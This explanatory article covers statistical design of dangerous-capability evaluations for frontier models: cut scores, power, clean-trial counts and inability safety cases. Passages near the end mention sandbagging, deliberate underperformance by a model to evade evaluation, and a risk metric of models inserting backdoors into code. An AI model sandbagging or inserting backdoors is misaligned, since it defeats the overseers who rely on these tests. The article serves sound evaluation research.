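# Designing evaluation item sets that can detect small differences in dangerous capabilities

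## What these evaluations measure and why small differences matter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much serious harm an AI model could help someone cause, or could cause by itself. AI developers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent testers run these evaluations, mostly in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. An evaluation consists of questions or tasks, called items, that the evaluator scores separately. The model makes one or more attempts (runs) at each item, and the share of runs that succeed estimates its success rate, the probability that it passes an item. The result informs a judgement about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

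An ordinary benchmark shows whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation should also show how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome than that actor's existing tools would. In one study the primer describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself. Written items are therefore a proxy for danger, and experts have to justify using them before statistics can help.

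TroubleshootingBench is a typical example from biology. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, PhD scientists wrote down 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves. For each protocol, they wrote three questions in which a subtle error makes the experiment fail, for a total of 156 items. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%.

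In cybersecurity, OpenAI uses ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 steps of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

Evaluations of automated AI research tend to use fewer and longer tasks. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, relied mainly on one such task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic's staff when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible.

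### From a score to a safeguard

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, stated that the company could not rule out this level in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first.

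Anthropic handles the same problem by offering one underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These measures are expensive, and the evidence for them often consists of scores that are close together. On a task that involves predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 65.9% and Sol 66.5% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, run by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The next model in the line also changed little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology and no "distinct step change".

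Some gaps between models are large enough to detect without a careful evaluation design. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with an infrastructure fault halting the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. These results cannot rank the two Astra models, and a threshold may fall between models this close. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. That difference mattered less than it might have, because both models already met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and received OpenAI's strongest safeguards so far.

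### Comparing models, passing a line, ruling a capability out

Evaluators use the same kind of data to answer different questions, and an item set that works well for one question may be a poor choice for another.

Some evaluations test whether model B is more capable than model A. For this purpose, neither score needs an absolute meaning. Both models should face the same items with comparable elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing power and training that bring out a model's best performance), and the items should have a real chance of producing different results for the two models. Developers use such comparisons to decide whether a safety judgement about one model also applies to the next. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. It saw no new concerning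 properties and gave Opus 5 the same rating. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of another Anthropic system card, says the February 2026 version of the company's safety policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Under this version, if a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how that affects its previous risk report.

Testing whether a model is above a cut score means comparing one model with one fixed number, the point on the evaluation's scale that somebody chose to represent the capability threshold, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. The useful items for this comparison are those that a model right at the cut score would pass about half the time, regardless of how well current models score. This is a reason to build a separate item set for each threshold, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does group its biology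 evaluations by whether they bear on the High or the Critical threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, illustrates the difficulty of judging models near a cut score with an example threshold of 25% correct answers. A model at 75% is clearly over it, but few people would call a model at 24.9% harmless and one at 25.1% risky, and the score alone gives no guidance on how to decide between them.

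Ruling out a capability is harder, because the evaluator has to show that something is absent. Luettgau and colleagues point out that when a conventional test finds no significant difference, the result is inconclusive. For example, the result of the laboratory trial with 153 participants means little for safety until we know how large an effect would have to be for a trial of that size to detect it.

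Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give this problem a mathematical form. They arrange tests in order of the severity of the danger each can reveal, and assume that a model fails every test above its true level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level the model passes. It can fall short of the truth but never exceed it, so it is a lower bound. Call the threshold y\* and the model's true level y. If the tests between the two reveal danger at a constant rate r per unit of severity, the probability of noticing the crossing is

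1 − exp(−r(y − y\*)).

With an illustrative r of 2, the tests detect a model one unit past the threshold 86% of the time, but a model a tenth of a unit past it only 18% of the time. Models that have just crossed the threshold are the hardest to detect, and adding more or better tests near the threshold would help by raising r. The calculation assumes that no model passes a test above its level, which makes detection look easier than it is, since lucky guesses and leaked answers can both lead a model to pass such a test.

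These questions can have different answers for the same model. METR believed Mythos 5.2 was a "substantial step" above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

### What 52 and 55 out of 100 can show

Suppose model A passes 52 of 100 items and model B passes 55, with one run per item. Is B more capable?

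The 100 items are a sample of the similar items that someone could have written, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For a success rate p measured on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 points for each model. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The observed gap of 3 points is less than half of that. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −11 to +17 points, so B may well be somewhat weaker than A, or much stronger.

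(This arithmetic treats the two scores as independent. If both models took the same items, comparing them item by item, which statisticians call paired analysis, usually gives a smaller standard error.)

People who have to act on the result commonly declare a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 14 points. This rule can produce a false alarm, which is declaring a difference where none exists, or a miss, which is failing to declare one that does exist. The 1.96 threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, so the chance of missing that difference is one minus the power.

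If B's true lead is 3 points, this test has a power of about 7%, barely more than the 5% chance of an alarm when the models are identical. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For this rule it is 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points (1.96 standard errors gives a power of one half, and another 0.84 raises it to 80%). A hundred items scored once each can reliably detect a rise from 45% to 65%, but they are close to useless for detecting a rise from 52% to 55%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of items.

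Larger margins still exceed sampling error under the same calculation. Astra's score of 48.44% on the 156 TroubleshootingBench items has a standard error of about 4 points if the items are independent, and slightly more if results on questions about the same protocol are correlated. Its 12-point lead over the expert line is about three standard errors, although the line itself is less certain because it is based on twelve people.

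The usual conventions of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are questionable in safety testing because they allow a 20% miss rate, four times the false-alarm rate. A false alarm causes delay and extra friction for legitimate users, whereas a miss puts a dangerous model into use behind weak safeguards, so it's hard to see why evaluators should allow misses more often.

### Ability, difficulty and the logit

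Percentages are an awkward ruler for capability. A rise from 52% to 55% on one set of items and a rise from 94% to 97% on another are both 3 points, but they needn't reflect the same improvement. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, deals with this by placing test-takers and items on a single scale. The simplest member of the family is the one-parameter logistic curve, also known as the Rasch model:

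P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model passes the item. The ability θ is the model's position on the scale, and the difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item. P depends only on the difference between θ and b. The unit of the scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Luettgau and colleagues use the same logit transformation to relate success rates to the factors that influence them.

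If all 100 items in the example were equally difficult, scores of 52% and 55% would put the two models 0.12 logits apart. The last column of the table shows how much a 0.12-logit difference changes the success rate on items of different difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Odds of success | Success rate | Gain from a further 0.12 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 to 20 | 4.7% | 0.6 points |
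| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 26.9% | 2.4 points |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 3.0 points |
| +1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 2.3 points |
| +3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 0.5 points |

The curve simplifies by assuming that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item, and that a model with very little ability passes almost nothing. The second assumption is false for multiple-choice questions with four options, because random guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The curve is still good enough to explain why the size of an item set is only part of its design.

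Of the other choices, the mix of difficulty probably matters most. An improvement that raises scores by 3 points on items matched to the models' ability will barely change them on items that both models almost always pass or almost always fail. OpenAI reports that Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort it tried, so the benchmark can no longer separate Astra from anything stronger. OpenAI was worried that Astra had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a set of 20 recent ones, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Twenty items were enough to detect a gap that wide, but by the arithmetic above, their minimum detectable effect is roughly 44 points if each is run once and scored pass or fail.

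The choice of scoring rule can matter just as much. Another of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 of 60, when refusals counted as failures, and 90% when they counted as successes. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 of 44, or 86%. The same answers fall below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two.

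## Stating a safety threshold as a test and ruling a capability out

The 80% line in OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge is a cut score, but the capability threshold it represents is stated in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists that even a well-resourced team currently needs to develop new weapons of this kind.

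The phrases "significantly help" and "stand in for" don't correspond to a percentage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives this abstractness as one reason it is hard to establish that a model has definitely reached a threshold. Evaluators need a great deal of threat modelling (working out who might cause which harm, and how) before they can design relevant tests, and even then they measure a proxy. Since they can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, they can instead check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

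Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the work into four steps. The developer specifies a risk metric, for example the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month. It constructs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk metric. The developer sets the cut score in this last step, as the proxy score below which it is willing to say that the risk stays acceptable.

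### Where cut scores come from

Developers often base the cut score on human experts' results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has multiple-choice questions about images, Anthropic considers a model's capability notable if it scores at least 0.221, the experts' average. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. An expert baseline is easy to interpret, but it depends on who took the test. OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile of twelve scientists, falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so replacing one or two people could shift it noticeably. Baselines also go out of date. The recent Claude models in Anthropic's comparison all score more than twice the virology baseline, so it no longer helps with decisions about them.

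Other cut scores are fixed numbers. Anthropic uses 0.80 for two long tasks in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A test on evading the screening systems of DNA-synthesis companies is stricter. Even its "low concern" level requires the model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens with at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 did so for one of the ten. This rule can miss a capable model. A model with an 80% chance on each pathogen would satisfy it only 11% of the time with a single attempt at each, although repeated attempts would raise that figure.

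Where no suitable baseline exists, evaluators can set a cut score with the Angoff method, a standard procedure in educational testing. Judges picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly. The cut score is the average of these estimates over items and judges. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the judges would picture a model that only just meets the threshold. Judges have to state how each item relates to the danger, and the cut score's standard error can be calculated from their disagreement. If ten judges' averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the cut score is uncertain by about 3 points before any model has taken the test.

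Evaluators can also derive the cut score directly from a threat model, and the result depends heavily on how easily an attacker can try again. If each attempt at an automated cyberattack has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can rerun it and recognise when it has worked has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Evaluators could defend a much higher cut score for a laboratory project in which every failure sets the work back by months.

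### How developers place a model below a threshold

Anthropic treated CB-1 and CB-2 differently in September 2026. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumed that Mythos 5.1 does, as it had for earlier models, and applied the matching safeguards. Once a developer has done that, the exact cut score hardly matters.

Anthropic concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. It drew partly on quantitative evidence, including an automated evaluation that compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in modelling and designing RNA sequences. But the reasons it gives for its conclusion are weaknesses that people observed: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only an expert is likely to catch.

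Much of this evidence came from experts who developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. A 4 would make a natural cut score because its definition is close to the wording of CB-2, but the panel is small for that purpose. If none of three raters gives a 4, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such experts who would give one is still 63%.

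A score above the threshold isn't conclusive either. In Anthropic's evaluation of influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair. A developer that raised them before seeing the score would avoid being suspected of finding faults only in results it dislikes.

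The determination for Mythos 5.2 in November followed the same pattern. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biology results from its system card. No research plan scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, and Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic could have answered that by fixing a rule in advance, such as "any plan that scores 6 out of 10 on feasibility".

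For automated AI research, Anthropic does use a number, a doubling of its own pace of progress. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because it saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to substituting for its research staff, especially senior ones. Nobody can measure such a speed-up precisely. Mowshowitz reports that by November METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

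The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons, so readers who compare determinations over time have to check that the threshold's wording stayed the same.

### Which hypothesis the evaluator has to reject

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. In an ordinary comparison, the null hypothesis is "no difference". If safety testing uses that default, an evaluation with few items favours release because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

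One of Anthropic's exercises shows how little a finding of "no difference" can mean. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts planned a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Two teams included plant pathologists, and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and Anthropic concluded that with the model's help, generalists largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. The lack of a difference points towards danger here, because it suggests that the model makes up for scarce expertise. But with only five teams, no ranking could have shown a difference at the 5% level, because two teams can occupy ten possible pairs of places, and the specialists would take the top two by chance one time in ten.

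The remedy is to make the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Let p be the model's success rate on dangerous items and p₀ the cut score. The evaluator may declare the model below the threshold only after rejecting p ≥ p₀. A small or noisy evaluation then leaves the model uncleared, which gives a developer that wants to release it a reason to pay for a better one. The choice of null hypothesis can change the verdict on identical evidence. For example, if the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, an estimated 1.9-fold speedup that might be as high as 3 doesn't establish that AI has reached it, so the model would pass a test that presumes safety. It would not be cleared by a test that presumes danger, because the estimate doesn't come close to ruling out a doubling.

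OpenAI followed the cautious rule with Astra, which it restricted before it had concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

Reversing the test also swaps the two kinds of error. The 5% limit now applies to clearing a dangerous model, and the looser 20% limit, which corresponds to 80% power, applies to holding back a safe one. This better reflects how serious each error is, though 5% and 20% are unlikely to be exactly right.

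### Showing that a new model is not much worse

Developers often want to clear a model by comparing it with an older one whose risks they have already assessed. No finite evaluation can prove that the new model is no more capable than the old one, so the evaluator has to choose a margin δ and try to reject the hypothesis that the new model is ahead by δ or more. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new drug is at most a stated amount worse than the established one.

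In the example of two models that pass 52 and 55 of 100 items, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the second model's lead is 3 + 1.645 × 7, or about 15 points. The evaluator can exclude a lead of 20 points but not one of 10. To exclude a lead of 5 points with 80% power when the models are equal, the evaluator would need to test each model on about 1,240 items, again treating the two scores as independent.

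Anthropic made a claim of this type in July 2026, when it assessed that Claude Opus 5 does not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5. Which model scores higher on the Virology Capabilities Test depends on the version of the test. Anthropic reports 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5 with its updated version, but 0.59 for Opus 5 and 0.56 for Mythos 5 with the older one. It does not regard these differences as meaningful, so in effect it accepts an unstated margin of at least 4 points.

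The margin should be the largest increase that would leave the risk acceptable under the threat model, and it should be measured from a fixed reference model. If each model only has to stay within 5 points of its predecessor, five releases can add 25 points without failing a test, which medical statisticians call biocreep. Mowshowitz worries similarly about the steady, modest gains in Anthropic's biology results, and doubts that the methodology will catch a step change in advance. Comparing every new model with the same old one would at least show how much the small gains have added up.

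### Counting clean trials

Ruling out a capability in a single model, without a comparison, is the simplest case to calculate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the one-sided test above to determine when an evaluator who observes k successes in n independent trials may conclude that the true success rate is below p₀. They derive exact tests from the binomial distribution. The usual standard-error formula is unreliable near zero. After no successes in ten runs, it gives an error of zero, as if the capability had been proved absent, but the exact calculation excludes only success rates above 26%.

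Suppose the cut score is 5%. A model that succeeds at exactly that rate fails n independent trials in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 trials without a success reject a 5% success rate at 95% confidence. To allow an occasional success, an evaluator can use 93 trials with at most one success, or 124 with at most two. A model at 5% has about the same chance of passing each design, but a model well below 5% is much more likely to pass the larger ones.

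| True success rate | Cleared by 59 trials, no success | Cleared by 93 trials, at most one | Cleared by 124 trials, at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% |

The 59-trial design needs few trials, but it fails almost half of the models whose true rate is only 1%. The evaluator has to choose the design before looking at the data. Someone who plans 59 trials but extends to 93 and then to 124 after seeing successes will clear a model whose true rate is 5% about 9% of the time. Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by setting their stopping rules in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that such a test can save up to 40% of the trials on average, at the same error rates, when the model lacks the capability.

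Lower cut scores require many more clean trials. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by p₀, which gives 299 for a cut score of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. This is plausible because many of the item sets described in system cards have well under 299 items, and even 59 independent long tasks would be a large evaluation.

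#### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test more than one capability. If a model sits exactly at the cut score for ten capabilities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%, assuming independent tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten, each is tested at the 0.5% level, and the number of clean trials needed for a 5% cut score rises from 59 to 104 per capability. The Simes correction sorts the ten p-values (the probability of a result at least this clean from a model at the cut score) from smallest to largest, and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1% and so on up to 5%. It rejects more easily than Bonferroni, but on its own it only rejects the hypothesis that the model has all ten capabilities, so ruling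 out a particular one requires a further procedure.

A developer needs a correction for multiple tests if it publishes ten separate negative claims and wants all ten to be reliable. It does not need one if it releases the model only when the model passes all ten tests, because a model with even one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

The all-or-nothing rule can cause safe models to fail. A model with a true rate of 1% on all ten capabilities would pass ten independent 59-trial tests only 0.3% of the time. To raise that chance above 80%, each capability needs about 208 trials with up to five successes allowed, or 2,080 trials altogether.

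### How far a clean result should move belief

Rejecting a 5% success rate at 95% confidence doesn't make it 95% likely that the model is safe. The probability that it is safe also depends on how likely danger was beforehand and how often a safe model would produce the same result. Kaur (2026) interprets clean results this way in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is mainly about prompts designed to draw harmful outputs from a model, but the same mathematics applies to successes on dangerous tasks.

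Let p_u be an unacceptable rate and p_s an acceptable one. After n independent trials without an event, the odds that the model is unacceptable change by the factor

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

With 5% as the unacceptable rate and 1% as the acceptable one, 59 clean trials give a Λ₀ of 0.088, which reduces the odds of danger elevenfold. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of danger at 8%, while someone who started at four to one for danger would still put it at 26%.

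Kaur's examples set the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable rate because a 50% reduction is a common claim in safety reports. This choice makes the two hypotheses harder to separate.

| Standard for a clean result | Trials at 1% | Trials at 0.1% | Trials at 0.01% | Trials at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model at this rate stays clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
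| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer can set the standard by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of an unnecessary delay. If a miss is L times as bad as a delay and the prior odds of danger are O₀, a developer minimising expected loss should clear the model only when Λ₀ is at most 1/(L × O₀). With L = 100 and even prior odds, a clean result has to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. When the test compares a 5% rate with a 1% rate, that takes 112 clean trials instead of the 59 needed under the 5% convention, and a model with a true rate of 1% would pass all 112 only about a third of the time. Estimates of L and O₀ are bound to be rough, but a developer that applies the 5% convention is also making assumptions about them, without stating them.

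A clean result, meaning no harmful responses, can be strong evidence, and Kaur objects to the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold when testing for a harm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, a clean result barely changes the odds (Λ₀ = 0.77), because a model with that harm rate would still get one 59% of the time. Clearing one model is also easier than comparing two. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

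For very rare events the required number exceeds anything an evaluator could run. If N is the most trials that are feasible and r is the ratio of the acceptable rate to the unacceptable one, then a clean result cannot reach the standard τ when the unacceptable rate is below about

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger at rates below 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says nobody has ruled out that weapons categories lie below this limit, though not that any particular one does, and recommends that evaluators bring other kinds of evidence for categories that might. The limit is much higher for tests with long tasks, because evaluators can run fewer trials. With 500 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds at rates below about 0.3%, or cut them a hundredfold at rates below about 1.8%. Evaluators may also have little time. SecureBio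 received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later.

#### What has to hold for the bound

Kaur's limit assumes independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. Repeated runs of one item, or prompts written from one template, tend to succeed and fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Published results often don't make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, with five sampled responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that caused trouble, but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience. In this framework, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires restarting the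 whole campaign with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

The scoring rule defines what counts as an event. A grader that also flags borderline outputs finds more events, which can lift a category above the limit. In a cyber evaluation, counting every run that reaches the faulty code would have the same effect. The evaluator would then have to infer the absence of complete attacks from the absence of partial progress. This is usually reasonable, because an attack must reach the flaw to exploit it.

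A procedure that separates dangerous models sharply from safe ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose a skilled campaign would draw out the capability 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from a safe one. A single campaign that fails to draw it out then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark at a rate of 0.1% needs about 4,400 prompts for the same effect. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 85% against a safe one, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. To know the 90% figure, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that certainly has the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

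The same logic applies to ordinary items. Suppose a model at the threshold would pass half of the items and a safe model only a tenth. A test that runs eight independent trials and clears any model with at most one success would clear the model at the threshold 4% of the time and the safe one 81% of the time. Ruling a capability out therefore takes many trials mainly because the cut score is set close to zero, and evaluators can avoid most of those trials if they find items that a model at the threshold passes half the time.

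### The inability argument

These calculations concern the success rate on a particular kind of item, and a developer still has to connect that rate to harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out this connection for cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context, and an inability argument is that the system isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable harm.

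The template divides cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a route to harm and a target. One example is a non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer can concentrate on the easiest risk models, on the grounds that a system that can't enable those attacks very likely can't enable harder ones. (Bova and colleagues similarly assume that an AI model fails every test above its level.) Next, the developer translates each risk model into proxy tasks, here hacking exercises, and uses expert opinion or baseline experiments to justify the choice. Finally, the developer presents evaluations on these tasks, with reasons to think that they brought out the system's real ability.

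A count of clean trials supports only the last of these links. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of items puts no upper limit on the rate under another unless the evaluator adds an assumption connecting the two. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski look for conditions under which results on some tests carry over to a whole family of tasks.

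Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success proves a model has a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, because better prompts, tools or training might have produced a success. Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on what a model can do. The two positions are closer when the danger is misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk if they were better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous abilities, though they think current evaluations fall well short of that. A model's failure would then be some evidence about what attackers with less skill and access than the evaluators could do with it, but little evidence about what a state's cyber forces could do, or what the model could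 do acting on its own with abilities nobody elicited.

Inability arguments are strongest for weak models. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But developers can rarely be sure that later improvements, such as better tools built around a model, won't make it dangerous, so the paper calls inability arguments conservative only when the developer shows a large margin of safety.

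According to the AI Security Institute, confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, for three reasons. Evaluators become less sure that the proxy tasks represent the real capability. An error in the threshold starts to matter, since a system just below it might still be dangerous. Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model, becomes more of a worry. When a model scores near zero, evaluators would have to be badly wrong on all three points before the conclusion changed, but near the threshold a small error on any one of them is enough. Sampling error also makes it hard to clear a model whose true rate is just below the threshold. With a cut score of 5%, even the 124-trial design clears a model with a true rate of 4% only 12% of the time.

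For more capable systems, the institute expects developers to argue from safeguards as well, while still relying on some claim of inability, such as that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Anthropic already combines the two for Mythos 5.1 in biology. It claims inability only for CB-2, but it still restricted access to advanced research biology because the model was already so capable.

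## How many items and repeated runs are needed to tell two models apart

The figure of 1,240 items for excluding a 5-point lead assumes that the two models' scores are independent. They rarely are, because evaluators normally give both models the same items, and an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Evaluators who account for this correlation can use fewer items. Running each item several times also helps, up to a limit that depends on the items and the models.

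### Item noise and run noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, divides the random error of a score into two parts. Let x be a model's success rate on one item. A single run scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its variance is x(1 − x). This is the run noise, and σ² stands for its average over the items. Success rates also differ from item to item, and their variance, Var(x), is the item noise. With n items and K runs of each, the variance of the model's score is

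[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n.

In Miller's main example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6. With one run per item these add up to 1/4, the same as p(1 − p) for a success rate of 50%. The simple standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) therefore includes both kinds of noise as long as the model attempts each item once. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the item noise.

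For the difference between models A and B, the run noise of the two models adds up, since their runs are independent. The item noise partly cancels:

[Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B) + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B] / n

The covariance is large when the two models tend to fail the same items. If the set happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the difference barely changes. In a paired analysis, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on every item and calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences, so difficulty that affects both models alike adds little to it.

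The first three terms together are ω², the variance across items of the gap between the two models' success rates. If B were exactly 3 points better than A on every item, ω² would be zero no matter how much the items differed in difficulty. It grows when the two models are good at different things.

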